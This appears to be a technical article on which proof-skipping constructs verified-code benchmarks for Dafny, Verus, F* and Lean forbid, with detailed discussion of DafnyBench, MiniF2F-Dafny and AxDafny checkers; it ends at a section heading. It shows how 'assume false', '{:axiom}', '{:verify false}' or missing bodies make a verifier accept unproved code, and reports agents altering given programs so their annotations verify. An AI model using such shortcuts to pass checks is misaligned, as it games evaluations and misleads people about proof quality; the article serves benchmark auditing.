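# Lists of forbidden constructs in verified-code benchmarks for Dafny, Verus, F* and Lean

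## What a verifier proves and what it takes on trust

A program verifier checks by mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. The proof covers every input the specification allows, while testing tries only some of them. Someone has to write the specification, and usually a good deal of proof as well. Researchers now ask language models to do much of that writing, and they score the results with benchmarks that count a solution as correct when the verifier accepts it.

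Every verifier has trusted constructs, which are keywords, attributes, declarations or options that make it accept something without proving it. A model that uses one can make the verifier accept an incorrect program. Benchmarks therefore publish denylists, which name the constructs that a solution may not contain and allow everything else.

These benchmarks use four verifiers. Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications and a verifier that runs as part of the compiler. Verus adds proofs to a subset of Rust. F* is a functional language that people have used to write verified cryptographic code. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a system for writing proofs that a machine can check.

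### From code to proof obligation

Specifications mostly consist of preconditions (`requires`), which a caller must satisfy, and postconditions (`ensures`), which the code must deliver. Here is a Dafny method that returns the larger of two integers:

```dafny
method Max(x: int, y: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= x && m >= y
  ensures m == x || m == y
{
  if x > y { m := x; } else { m := y; }
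}
```

Q stands for the two `ensures` lines together. The verifier starts with Q at the end of the body and works backwards, computing what must hold before each statement for Q to hold at the end. For the assignment `m := x`, it replaces m with x in Q. For an `if`, it computes a separate formula for each branch, which must hold only when that branch is taken. The formula it reaches at the start of the body is a proof obligation, which it must prove before it accepts the code. Here the obligation amounts to "if x > y, then x meets Q, and otherwise y does". This is true for all integers, so Dafny accepts the method.

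The University of Washington's *Practice*, a set of course notes from 2026, works through nearly the same program but requires only that the result be at least as large as both inputs. A body that returned x² + y² would meet that specification, since the square of an integer is never smaller than the integer. The verifier proves only that the code meets its specification, so a person must judge whether the specification captures what people mean by "maximum".

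Two more statements matter for everything that follows. Suppose Q is the goal that must hold after the statement:

| Statement | What the verifier must prove before it |
|---|---|
| `assert P` | P and Q |
| `assume P` | P implies Q |

For `assert P`, the verifier must prove P and can then use it to prove a later condition Q. `assume P` can only make the work easier, because the verifier has to prove Q just for the cases where P holds and doesn't have to check that P holds.

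Now break `Max` by replacing its whole body with `m := x`. The obligation simplifies to x ≥ y, which fails for x = 1 and y = 2, and Dafny reports an error. Then add one line:

```dafny
{
  m := x;
  assume false;
}
```

The goal just before the new line is "false implies Q". An implication with a false left-hand side is true whatever Q is, so the goal holds for every x and y, and Dafny reports no postcondition error. But the method still returns 1 as the larger of 1 and 2.

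Dafny's reference manual describes `assume false` as disabling all verification after it. Earlier assertions must still be proved. If the body contains `assert P` before the `assume false`, and Q is what has to hold afterward, the combined obligation is "P and (false implies Q)", which reduces to P. A solution can therefore contain `assume false` and still include a fair amount of real proof.

Verifiers constantly assume things, so the rule for `assume` is not a defect. Dafny's documentation lists the facts that the verifier takes as known while it proves an assertion: the preconditions of the method it is in, the invariants of the surrounding loop, the postconditions of any code already called, and earlier `assert` and `assume` statements. A loop invariant is a claim that holds on every pass through a loop, and it spares the verifier from unrolling the loop. In the University of Washington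 notes, the translation of every loop includes an `assume false`. The verifier proves that one pass through the body preserves the invariant, and the `assume false` then cuts off that branch because nothing remains to check there.

Nearly every fact on Dafny's list of assumptions is proved elsewhere. The verifier proves a precondition at each call, and it proves a loop invariant on entry to the loop and again after one pass. The exception is the programmer's own `assume`, which has no corresponding proof obligation.

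A similar gap can arise at a function call, because the verifier checks the caller using only the called function's specification, not its body. The Verus guide's chapter *Preconditions (requires clauses)* shows this with a function that multiplies its input by 8. Verus cannot prove that calling it on 10 returns 80 until the function has a postcondition to that effect, even though the body computes it. Relying on specifications lets the verifier handle each function separately, and it is safe as long as the verifier checks each body against its own postcondition. If the body is missing, or an annotation tells the verifier to skip it, callers still rely on an unproved postcondition.

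### Solvers and kernels

Dafny, Verus and F* send most of their proof obligations to an SMT solver (usually Z3), a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. According to F*'s documentation, the verifier gives Z3 the negation of the claim. If Z3 returns "unsat", no values satisfy the negation, so the claim holds.

Solvers often need annotations to verify a correct program. In one of the University of Washington examples, a correct program adds up the integers below n, but the loop invariant mentions only the counter, not the running total. Z3 produces a "counterexample" with n = 6 and a total of 16, where the real total is 15. The program would never reach that state, but the invariant doesn't rule it out. A stronger invariant fixes the problem, and finding such annotations is a large part of what a model must do in verified-code benchmarks. This can be hard, and using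 `assume` is an obvious way to avoid it.

F*'s *Interfacing with an SMT solver* states that F* relies on the correctness of both its translation into logic and the Z3 solver, and that it never builds a proof object for facts it establishes with Z3. F* users can also write explicit proofs, but they don't have to. The translation and the solver are therefore part of the trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for a verification result to mean what it appears to mean.

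In Lean, by contrast, a proof is a piece of data that a small program called the kernel checks step by step. Lean has plenty of automation for finding proofs, but a bug in that automation should not cause Lean to accept an invalid proof, because the kernel checks whatever the automation produces.

Lean's kernel accepts axioms, which are statements taken as true without proof. Three are standard and harmless. Users can declare more, but Lean's language reference warns that false or mutually inconsistent axioms undermine every proof that depends on them. It adds that Lean tracks which axioms each proof uses. The command `#print axioms` prints this list, the axiom report, for any theorem.

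Suppose someone states as a Lean theorem that an incorrect `Max` is correct, and closes the proof with `sorry`, Lean's marker for an unfinished proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning. `sorry` invokes an axiom named `sorryAx`, which Lean's reference says "can be used to prove anything". The axiom reports for that theorem and every later theorem that builds on it list `sorryAx`. Dafny's `assume false` leaves no such trace in the solver's answer, which is "unsat" whether the program is correct or the assumptions are contradictory.

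### Why the constructs exist

Most of these constructs are tools for unfinished work. A programmer stuck on one step can assume it, check that the rest of the proof goes through, and come back to it later. Verus' *Using assert and assume to develop proofs* shows how to do this, and the Verus guide's chapter on preconditions says a complete proof should contain no `assume`. F*'s chapter on the solver sets the same standard for `assume` and `admit`. The manual for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, lists `sorry` among the commands that should not appear in a final proof.

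Other uses are permanent, because real programs print to screens and call unverified libraries, and the verifier needs a specification for that outside code. Verus's guide marks a printing function `external_body` for this reason, so the verifier uses the function's specification without checking its body.

Trusting a specification for external code is legitimate, but an honest mistake in it can undermine a proof. Dafny's manual gives the example of an external method that takes a natural number n and is declared to return a random natural number smaller than n. No natural number is smaller than 0, so the declaration is impossible to satisfy when a caller passes 0, which has the same logical effect as `assume false`. The manual suggests adding a precondition that n is positive, along with a wrapper that tests the result at run time.

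Some facts about the machine or the operating system can't be established by reasoning about the program. Sourceware's *Pragma Assume*, documentation for the Ada language, reserves Ada's `assume` for facts about the external environment. Its example is a program that needs a certain integer type to be at least 64 bits wide. The programmer has to check this outside the program, and the annotation records the dependency. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* says more generally that a project's correctness depends on any assumptions it makes as well as on the verification.

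These are the basic constructs in each language:

| Verifier | Construct | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume` | Takes a claim as true from that point on, with a warning |
| Dafny | `{:axiom}` | Takes a postcondition as true without proof; on an `assume`, silences the warning |
| Dafny | `{:extern}` | Marks code written outside Dafny, whose specification the verifier takes as given |
| Dafny | `{:verify false}` | Skips verification of a function or method altogether |
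| Verus | `assume` | Tells the solver to accept a claim as fact |
| Verus | `admit` | Accepts whatever remains to prove at that point, as `assume(false)` does |
| Verus | `external_body` | Keeps a function's specification and ignores its body |
| F* | `assume` | Accepts a claim for the rest of the function |
| F* | `admit` | Stands in for a value or proof of any type |
| Lean | `sorry` | Closes any goal, by way of `sorryAx` |
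| Lean | `axiom` | Declares a statement true with no proof |

The full lists are longer, and some of the constructs on them have no keyword. For example, a Dafny lemma (a stated fact with its own proof) passes the verifier if its author leaves out the proof, although the compiler flags the omission.

### What a benchmark has to check

A benchmark accepts a solution only if the verifier succeeds, the specification is the one the benchmark set, and the solution contains no forbidden construct.

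Each of the three checks catches errors that the others miss. Dafny accepts the broken `Max` with `assume false` against its original specification, so only the ban on constructs stops it. A broken `Max` with both `ensures` lines deleted contains nothing forbidden, and Dafny correctly verifies it because there are no postconditions left to prove. Only a comparison with the original specification catches that. The verifier is needed to reject solutions that pass both of these checks but are still wrong.

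People who check machine-written proofs have arrived at much the same combination. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits*, a chapter on having AI agents write F* proofs, suggests running the verifier with an option that turns any `assume` or `admit` into an error. It then calls for an audit of whether the agent changed the definitions and signatures it started from, and whether it ran the verifier with the prescribed command. Axiom's *verify proof*, the documentation of a Lean checker, lists grounds for rejection that include a changed theorem statement, any use of `sorry`, and any axiom outside a permitted set (an allowlist).

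A benchmark can search for forbidden constructs in several places, of which the source text is the simplest. A source scan looks for words such as `assume` in the file that the model returns, which takes a few lines of code and no knowledge of the verifier's internals. However, a carelessly written scan will reject a solution because a comment mentions the word or a variable is called `assumed`.

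A checker can instead work on the parsed program, the structured form that the verifier builds from the text. This form leaves out comments and distinguishes an `assume` statement from a name that contains those letters. The checker still needs a list of structures to look for.

The benchmark can also rely on the verifier to detect assumptions by running it in a mode that reports or rejects them, as with the F* option above. The verifier's developers then maintain the list of what counts as an assumption, and they are better placed than benchmark designers to know when the language gains a new one.

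In Lean, a checker can examine the finished proof. Lean's reference recommends running `#print axioms` on a theorem and confirming that only the three standard axioms appear. This catches a `sorry` anywhere in the theorem's dependencies, however it is written in the source. Dafny and Verus have no direct equivalent, because the solver's result doesn't record which of the facts it used were proved. A benchmark for those languages has to inspect the program or query the verifier.

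## DafnyBench and its list of two forbidden constructs

In early 2024 the two largest benchmarks for verified code held 66 and 153 programs. Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) assembled 782 Dafny programs, totaling about 53,000 lines of code, in *DafnyBench*. They collected roughly 15,000 public Dafny files from GitHub, removed near-duplicates, and kept the files that Dafny 4.3.0 could verify and that contained both postconditions and proof annotations. This left 556 programs, and the other 226 came from two smaller benchmarks, Clover and dafny-synthesis.

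Every program therefore came with a proof that Dafny accepts. To turn a program into a task, the researchers deleted all its `assert` statements and loop invariants and left no marks where they had been. A model has to put back enough annotations for Dafny to verify the program again. The task supplies the code and the specification, so DafnyBench measures only proof writing.

A model gets up to ten attempts at each program, and after a failed attempt it receives Dafny's error message. These were the scores in June 2024:

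| Model | Programs solved |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 28.0% |
| No model | 26.9% |

Dafny can verify 26.9% of the programs even with every annotation deleted, so a model that returned each file unchanged would get that score. If Claude 3 Opus solved all of those, it solved about 56% of the programs that needed annotations. Error messages helped only modestly, with the best models solving about 54% of the programs on the first try and levelling off near 65% by the fifth.

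### The success rule and the binary search example

Loughridge and colleagues count a solution as a success if it meets three conditions:

1. Dafny verifies the program.
2. The model has kept all the `requires` and `ensures` statements.
3. The model has not used `{:verify false}` or `assume false`.

The third condition is DafnyBench's entire denylist. Clover had proposed a more elaborate test, a six-way consistency check between code, documentation and annotations, but DafnyBench did not adopt it.

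Their paper illustrates the rule with four versions of a binary search, which looks for a number x in a sorted array and returns its position, or −1 if x is absent. The first version has two loop invariants: the search range stays inside the array, and x doesn't occur in the parts already ruled out. Dafny reports "3 verified, 0 errors".

The second version has no invariants, and Dafny reports two errors. It can't prove that the loop reads the array at a valid position or that x is absent when the method returns −1.

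The third version has no invariants either, but its first statement is `assume false`. Everything Dafny failed to prove comes after that statement, so both errors disappear and Dafny prints "3 verified, 0 errors", the same summary line as for the real proof.

In the fourth version, the method has the attribute `{:verify false}`, which tells Dafny not to verify it. The benchmark counts the second, third and fourth versions as failures.

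The search code is the same in all four versions, and it is correct. As long as the model doesn't change the code, a forbidden construct can't introduce a bug into a DafnyBench program. It can only distort the score by giving the model credit for a proof it didn't write.

### What the two entries leave out

Read literally, the rule forbids one particular assumption, but assuming any other claim that can't be true has the same effect. Assuming something true is also a problem. A model that assumed the missing facts about the binary search, all of them true, would skip the work that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

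`assume {:axiom} false` has the same effect as `assume false` but without the warning. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) uses this form as the placeholder in some of its Dafny tasks and plain `assume false` in others. A search for the exact phrase `assume false` finds only the plain form, though most readers would take DafnyBench's rule to cover both.

The rule also doesn't mention lemmas marked `{:axiom}`, which Dafny accepts without a proof. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of competition mathematics, uses such a lemma to state the change-of-base formula for logarithms. This is legitimate because the lemma belongs to a library that every model receives. But a model that added an axiom lemma to a DafnyBench solution could use it to state the hard step of the proof, then cite that step without proving it.

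Declarations marked `{:extern}` raise the same problem, since Dafny assumes their specifications without proof. DafnyBench programs are single files that don't need outside libraries, so a model probably has no good reason to add an `{:extern}` declaration.

The second condition also has a gap, because it protects the `requires` and `ensures` statements but not the definitions they rely on or the executable code. For example, the binary search requires that `sorted(a)` holds, and `sorted` is a separate function. A model could change the meaning of that requirement by editing the function, without touching the `requires` line.

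*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which agents altered the given program, for example by changing a variable's initial value, so that their annotations would verify. Checkers that compared strings missed these changes, which inflated the agents' scores. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026), a system that helps models write Dafny annotations, includes a component that blocks any change to the program's logic.

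### The script and the prompts

The script that enforces a benchmark's rule can differ from the published rule. DafnyBench's evaluation script is called `fill_hints.py`, according to the project's README on Hugging Face. Neither the README nor the paper specifies whether the script searches the program's text or the parsed program, or what text it would search for.

A script that rejected every occurrence of the word `assume` would be stricter than the paper's rule. It would catch `assume {:axiom} false` and assumptions of any other claim, but miss axiom lemmas and `{:extern}`. A script that searched only for the two listed phrases would miss all four.

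The prompts printed in the paper don't mention `assume` or `{:verify false}`, so they don't tell the models about the ban. They ask for "the strongest possible annotations", with loop invariants and `assert` statements as examples followed by "etc." They also tell the model to keep the signature, preconditions and postconditions, and never to modify the given lines.

The prompt's instruction about given lines indirectly rules out `{:verify false}`, because the attribute goes on the line that declares the method. An `assume` goes on its own line and breaks no instruction in the prompt. A model that adds one may be using a normal Dafny statement to get past an error, so a violation of the denylist is weak evidence that the model meant to cheat, though the score is the same either way.

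### Criticism of the evaluation

In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Bakšys and colleagues explain that their validator is meant to stop solutions from strengthening preconditions, weakening postconditions or introducing unsound axioms. They report seeing these problems in DafnyBench, "where weak evaluation scripts allowed such violations".

If Bakšys and colleagues are right, the script failed to enforce even the clearly stated parts of the rule, which from the start forbade changes to preconditions and postconditions. However, they make the criticism in a single sentence and don't give an example, identify the models involved or count the solutions affected. The journal version of *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2025), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, came out before the criticism and so doesn't address it.

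The reports of altered programs are consistent with each other, but they aren't independent evidence. Bouissou and Zetzsche worked on both DafnyPro and MiniF2F-Dafny, and Banerjee on both DafnyPro and SEVerA.

The closest figures to a count are second-hand. *Dafny Program Verification on DafnyBench (test)*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists "violation rates" on DafnyBench and credits them to SEVerA. The rates are 8.2% for a "DafnyBench baseline" and 10.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on its own. The column labels suggest that a violation means a changed program rather than a trusted construct. On that reading, excluding violations lowers the baseline's score from 84% to 81.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 71.1% to 68.7%. Both scores drop by only 2.4 points, much less than the violation rates, presumably because most of the changed programs failed to verify anyway.

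These figures don't show how many solutions used an `assume`, an axiom lemma or an `{:extern}` declaration. This should be fairly easy to check for the 2024 results, since the Hugging Face README lists a folder of the programs that the models returned. Someone could search those files for every trusted construct in Dafny's manual and recompute the scores.

### Scores since 2024

In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues ran newer models on the same 782 tasks, with the original prompts and metric, and ten attempts. They raised the response limit from 4,096 to 8,196 tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89.2% of the tasks, and 96.8% were solved by at least one of the seven models tested.

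Their abstract describes this as progress from 68% to 96%, which compares one model in 2024 with seven models combined in 2025. Between single models, the score rose from 67.8% to 89.2%, which is still a large improvement. If both models solved every program that Dafny can verify alone, the share of the remaining programs they solved rose from about 56% to about 85%. Some of the other scores are harder to interpret, because Bursuc and colleagues attribute GPT-5's score of only 72.0% to the token limit, and three of the seven models ran on fewer than 700 of the tasks.

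The rerun kept the original metric, including its two-item denylist. For 89.2% of the programs, Claude Opus 4.1 returned a file that Dafny accepted and the DafnyBench metric did not reject. The share with a complete proof could be lower. The combined figure is more susceptible to wrongly accepted solutions than any single model's score, because one such solution from any of the seven models is enough to mark a program as solved.

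The comparison over time has a similar weakness, because neither paper reports how often models used unlisted constructs. The comparison overstates the improvement in proof writing if newer models use them more often than Claude 3 Opus did, and understates it if they use them less often.

Results from 2026 help somewhat, because they come with stricter checks:

| Source | System | Programs solved |
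|---|---|---|
| Loughridge and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Seven models combined | 96.8% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | DafnyPro with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% |

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score for a single system. Its agent, which drafts, checks and revises annotations, solved 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper describes its evaluation as the original DafnyBench protocol, but the agent also rejects its own drafts if they contain any `assume`, `{:axiom}` or `{:extern}`.

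AxDafny reports a lead of 6.5 percentage points over DafnyPro, which it describes as the best earlier result. This comparison leaves out the 2025 rerun, where Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 3.5 points below AxDafny. AxDafny was also allowed up to 20 attempts, twice as many as the models in the rerun.

AxDafny's result makes the earlier scores more believable, because a system can evidently solve more than 90% of the programs without the constructs that DafnyBench's list omits. However, it doesn't show that the earlier models avoided those constructs.

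The verifier also changed over this period. Loughridge and colleagues selected the programs with Dafny 4.3.0, while Bursuc and colleagues list version 4.11.0 for their experiments. A newer version may prove some programs with fewer annotations, or fail on proofs that the older one accepted. Bursuc and colleagues don't report how many of the 782 programs Dafny 4.11.0 verifies without a model, so the 26.9% baseline may not hold for their scores. The change probably doesn't account for most of the 21-point rise, but separating its effect from the models' would require running both versions on the same solutions.

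## Later Dafny benchmarks: longer lists and the verifier's own warnings

Two later Dafny benchmarks ban more constructs than DafnyBench does. MiniF2F-Dafny, from Bakšys and colleagues, contains competition mathematics problems. LiveCodeBench-Pro-Dafny contains programming problems, and Breen and colleagues published it with their AxDafny agent in June 2026. Both lists are still short compared with the one in Dafny's reference manual, which documents more than a dozen ways to leave something unproved.

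### Statements that assume

A plain `assume` produces a warning and stops the program from compiling. A programmer takes responsibility for the claim by adding `{:axiom}`, which removes the warning and lets the program compile.

The word `assume` can also appear inside an assignment. The statement `y :| P` gives `y` some value that satisfies `P`, and Dafny must prove that such a value exists. In the form `y :| assume P`, Dafny skips that proof. If no such value exists, every later proof obligation holds trivially, as it does after `assume false`. The operator `:-` normally passes a call's failure on to the caller, but when `assume` follows it, the verifier assumes that the call succeeds.

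The `expect` statement is easier to overlook. The verifier treats `expect P` like `assume P`, but the compiler adds a run-time check that halts the program if P is false. That check makes `expect` reasonable in ordinary programming, but a benchmark that runs only the verifier never executes the check, so `expect` is an unproved assumption there.

### Declarations that Dafny doesn't check

With `{:axiom}` on a method, Dafny skips the proof that the body meets the postcondition but still checks that the preconditions and postconditions are well formed, for instance that they never divide by zero. `{:verify false}` turns off those checks too, and Dafny's manual discourages it for that reason. In both cases the compiler can still produce code from the body, so a method with an unproved postcondition can run.

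When a declaration is marked `{:extern}`, Dafny assumes that the outside code meets its contract (the preconditions and postconditions). It also leaves any Dafny body in the declaration out of the compiled program, so the verifier may reason about one body while the program runs another.

Code can omit a proof or a body without any keyword. The verifier accepts methods and functions without bodies, just as it accepts lemmas without proofs. It also accepts a loop without a body, and the code after the loop can then use the loop's invariants. A `forall` statement, which proves a claim for every value in some range, can omit its proof too. Dafny allows all of this so that programmers can postpone parts of their work. According to the manual, the compiler reports what is missing, so a benchmark that stops at verification does not get those reports.

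### Attributes that narrow the check

The `{:only}` attribute lets programmers verify one part of a long file. When it is on a method, Dafny skips every method, function and lemma in the file that lacks the attribute. When it is on an `assert`, Dafny treats the other assertions in that declaration as assumptions and doesn't check the declaration's postconditions. The attribute is meant for temporary use, and Dafny always issues a warning about it.

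`{:selective_checking}` turns a method's assertions into assumptions, except those reachable from a marked starting point. The manual describes that starting point as the inverse of `assume false`, since it disables verification of the code before it instead of the code after it. The manual doesn't mention a warning.

`decreases *` switches off the check that a loop or method terminates. Dafny still proves the postconditions, but only for runs that finish. A method that loops forever can therefore pass verification whatever its postconditions are, so such a proof is weak evidence that a program a model wrote from scratch is correct.

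Beyond these documented cases, Dafny's manual lists about 60 attribute names, found by scanning the source code, under the heading "Other undocumented verification attributes". It explains a few of them elsewhere, including `{:selective_checking}`, but doesn't describe most of them. Someone compiling a denylist from the manual couldn't tell which of the undescribed attributes belong on it.

### A second spelling for existing attributes

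Dafny's attribute syntax is also changing. `@IsolateAssertions` on the line above a method replaces `{:isolate_assertions}` inside its declaration. The new forms in Dafny's manual include `Axiom`, `Verify` with a Boolean argument, and `VerifyOnly`, which is presumably the counterpart of `{:only}`.

Two of the attributes that benchmarks ban now have a second spelling, which a source scan for `{:axiom}` or `{:verify false}` would miss. The new syntax currently applies only to declarations, so it doesn't affect `assume {:axiom}`, and the manual's list has no new form of `{:extern}`. Dafny rewrites the new attributes into the old ones internally, so a checker that inspects the program after this step has to look for only the old form.

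The change isn't finished, and according to the manual, the section will be rewritten once all attributes have moved. Dafny has also turned `{:opaque}`, which hides a function's body from proofs, into an ordinary keyword and removed `{:heapQuantifier}`. Neither is a trusted construct, but trusted constructs could change in the same ways. DafnyBench selected its programs with Dafny 4.3.0, while Bakšys and colleagues and Breen and colleagues both used 4.11.0, so a list written for DafnyBench would have needed rechecking before the later benchmarks adopted it.

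### How the MiniF2F-Dafny validator works

MiniF2F-Dafny translates 488 problems from a Lean benchmark and reserves half of them for testing. Each problem is a lemma with preconditions, postconditions and an empty body, and the model has to write the proof. Dafny can verify some of the lemmas with the body left empty, including the first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 have no common factor greater than 1.

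The validator first runs Dafny and reads its results in JSON, a structured text format. According to Dafny's manual, each error or warning has its own record with the file name, position, severity code and message. The validator can therefore identify which file a warning came from without inferring it from the message.

It then splits the lemma into its signature, preconditions and postconditions and compares each with the original. The preconditions must match exactly, since an extra one would narrow the claim. The model must keep all the original postconditions but may add more, because a lemma that proves more still implies the original.

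Next, the validator scans for `:axiom` attributes and `assume` statements. Finally, it rejects the solution if Dafny issued any warning or error about the problem file.

The scan and the warning rule each catch constructs that the other misses. `assume {:axiom}` produces no warning, but the scan finds it. Bakšys and colleagues don't list `{:only}`, but it always produces a warning, so the validator rejects it. If Dafny's developers add a trusted construct that produces a warning, the validator will reject it without any change to its list.

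This works only where Dafny issues a warning. The paper's description of the scan doesn't mention `{:verify false}`, which was half of DafnyBench's list, or `{:extern}`, and Dafny's manual doesn't mention a warning for either. Similarly, the prompt requires complete proofs for helper lemmas, but the validator has no separate check for missing bodies. Running a small example of each construct through Dafny 4.11.0 would show whether the warning rule catches them.

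When the validator rejects a solution, the model receives a message identifying which clause changed or which construct was at fault. The model gets four independent attempts at each problem, with up to three corrections in each. The prompt also forbids `assume` and `{:axiom}`. DafnyBench's prompts did not, so an `assume` in a MiniF2F-Dafny solution is clearer evidence that the model ignored the rules than one in a DafnyBench solution.

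### Why library warnings are exempt

Every problem in MiniF2F-Dafny includes two shared files. `definitions.dfy` contains 81 mathematical definitions, and `library.dfy` contains 174 lemmas about them. Dafny has no built-in logarithm or complex number, so the benchmark declares many such functions with `{:axiom}` and describes them through postconditions. For example, the sum over a set is 0 if the set is empty, and otherwise equals the value at any one element plus the sum over the rest.

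Without the exemption, the validator would reject correct solutions because of warnings from these files, which the models didn't write. The exemption is based on file name, so the same axiom that is allowed in the library is still rejected in the model's file.

The exemption also means that every score depends on the library being correct. Bakšys and colleagues have reduced that dependence by proving 128 of the 160 lemmas they originally marked as axioms. Dafny proved 58 of these automatically, and a language model wrote proofs for the other 70, which Dafny checked. They also removed the definitions file and reran the 201 problems that Dafny solves with an empty proof. Of these, 142 still verified, so most of the results without a model don't depend on the axiomatized definitions.

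However, at least one of the definitions appears to be inconsistent as printed in the paper. The function `log` has no precondition, and its three postconditions require the result to be positive exactly when x > 1, negative exactly when x is between 0 and 1, and zero exactly when x = 1. If x is zero or negative, no real number satisfies all three, because the result can't be positive, negative or zero. Requiring x to be positive would fix this, as a similar precondition does for the random-number method in Dafny's manual.

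A proof could rely on this contradiction by accident, even if the model's file contains no forbidden construct. The public repository may have a corrected version, and nothing in the paper suggests that the flaw changed a score. But no scan of a model's solution could detect the flaw, because it is in the part that the validator trusts.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 153 of the 244 test problems (62.7%). Dafny alone solved 95, so the model supplied working proofs for 58 (about 39%) of the 149 problems that needed them. Bakšys and colleagues don't report how many attempts the validator rejected for an `assume`, an axiom or a changed clause.

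### AxDafny's checks

Before AxDafny's agent runs Dafny on a draft, it checks the text in two ways. The first check extracts the `requires` and `ensures` clauses from the original and new files and confirms that all the original clauses are still there. The second scans the source and rejects `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}`, `assume` and `{:extern}`. This list is much better than DafnyBench's and covers all four omissions discussed in the previous section.

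The clause check is looser than MiniF2F-Dafny's. Breen and colleagues allow new clauses because helper methods and lemmas need their own specifications. As they describe it, though, the check would also allow an extra precondition on the main method, which would make the task easier. MiniF2F-Dafny prevents this by requiring the lemma's own preconditions to match the originals exactly.

A draft that passes both checks and verifies then goes to a second language model, which looks for cheating that the fixed checks can't recognize. The paper gives the example of a predicate rewritten so that it is always true. DafnyBench's rule has the same gap, as the `sorted` example showed. The second model could also flag an added precondition or an unlisted construct, but Breen and colleagues don't report how often it catches cheating or how often it rejects legitimate drafts.

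They also don't report how many drafts the source scan rejected. That count would be the most useful figure for judging older results, since it would show how often current models use these constructs when they get stuck. The agent's logs should contain it, because the agent sends the offending lines back to the model as feedback.

### Two acceptance rules

Breen and colleagues score finished solutions by rules that are separate from the agent's checks and differ between the two benchmarks they use. For DafnyBench, they follow the original protocol and rule out vacuous proofs "such as" `assume false` or `{:verify false}`. For LiveCodeBench-Pro-Dafny, they rule out shortcuts "including" `assume` or `{:extern}` and forbid changes to the definitions and functions supplied with the task. An appendix adds `{:verify false}` to this list.

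Neither rule mentions `{:axiom}`, although the agent's own scan does. The words "such as" and "including" show that the rules' lists are not exhaustive, so a reasonable reader would assume that an axiom lemma breaks the rules, but a program needs an exact list. The difference hardly matters for AxDafny's own results, because every draft had to pass the longer list first. It matters more for other systems, which are checked only by the benchmark's scoring script.

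DafnyBench also has two settings in the paper. In the standard setting, models add only annotations such as invariants and assertions. The looser setting also allows helper lemmas, which raised AxDafny's score from 88.9% to 92.0% with GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort. Helper lemmas are a normal part of proof writing, so banning them excludes some honest solutions, but allowing them makes it more important to check for `{:axiom}` and missing bodies.

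### What the scores show

LiveCodeBench-Pro-Dafny has 250 tasks. Each comes with a problem description and a formal specification, and the model has to write the program and its proof.

| Tasks | AxDafny | GPT-5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (100) | 75% | 13% |
| Medium (100) | 52% | 14% |
| Hard (50) | 28% | 4% |
| All (250) | 56.4% | 11.6% |

AxDafny had up to 20 attempts with feedback, so the comparison mostly measures the value of retrying. The model also matters. In a separate comparison, AxDafny verified 86 of the easy tasks with GPT-5.5 at medium effort and 52 with Claude Opus 4.5.

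Breen and colleagues then compiled the verified programs to Python and ran them on the original competition's tests. Of the 127 verified programs for easy and medium tasks, 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none failed with a wrong answer.

This is useful evidence about trusted constructs because it doesn't depend on a denylist. If the checks had let through many unproved programs, some would probably have produced wrong answers. But 70% of the programs hit a resource limit, so the tests provide little evidence about whether those were correct. Breen and colleagues attribute the failures to slow algorithms, which the specifications don't forbid, and to slow Python versions of Dafny's data structures. A program that never terminates would also run out of time, so checking the verified files for `decreases *` would be worthwhile.

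They also tested whether the specifications reject trivial programs. No placeholder implementation verified. In the 234 cases where they could test a program altered to return a constant or empty output, none of the altered programs verified either. A model therefore can't get credit on those tasks for a trivial program unless it bypasses the proof.

### The audit command

Dafny's developers maintain a list of trusted constructs in `dafny audit`, a command that reports anything in a program that might limit what verification establishes. The command must have been added in version 3.9.0 or later, because earlier versions of Dafny had options but no commands. The table compares Dafny's list with the constructs named in the benchmarks' published descriptions.

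| Construct | DafnyBench | MiniF2F-Dafny | AxDafny's scan | `dafny audit` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `assume` | Only `assume false` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `{:axiom}` on a declaration | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `{:verify false}` | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| `{:extern}` with a contract | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missing body | No | No | No | Yes |
| `decreases *` | No | No | No | Yes |
| `{:only}` | No | Through its warning | No | No |
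| `expect` | No | No | No | No |
| `{:selective_checking}` | No | No | No | No |

The audit covers more than any of the benchmarks. Its most important addition is missing bodies, because a source scan has no keyword to search for. It reports a missing body on a loop, a `forall` statement, or any declaration with a postcondition. It doesn't list `expect`, which it recommends as a replacement for `assume`. That recommendation makes sense for software that will run. Dafny's manual doesn't specify whether the audit's entry for `assume` statements includes the assignment form `:| assume`.

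A benchmark script has to read the audit command's report, because the command returns exit code 0, the usual sign of success, even when it has findings. Many of the constructs it reports will also be legitimate, as in the MiniF2F-Dafny library. The command has an option that compares its report with an earlier one and fails if they differ. A benchmark could therefore audit both the original task and the solution, and reject any new findings. The script would probably have to match findings by declaration, since added lines would shift the positions of the old ones.

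Neither Bakšys and colleagues nor Breen and colleagues mention using `dafny audit`, perhaps partly because the manual describes it as under development. But running it alongside an existing scan would take very little extra time, since it only parses and type-checks the program and doesn't repeat the proofs.

### Warnings as errors and other options

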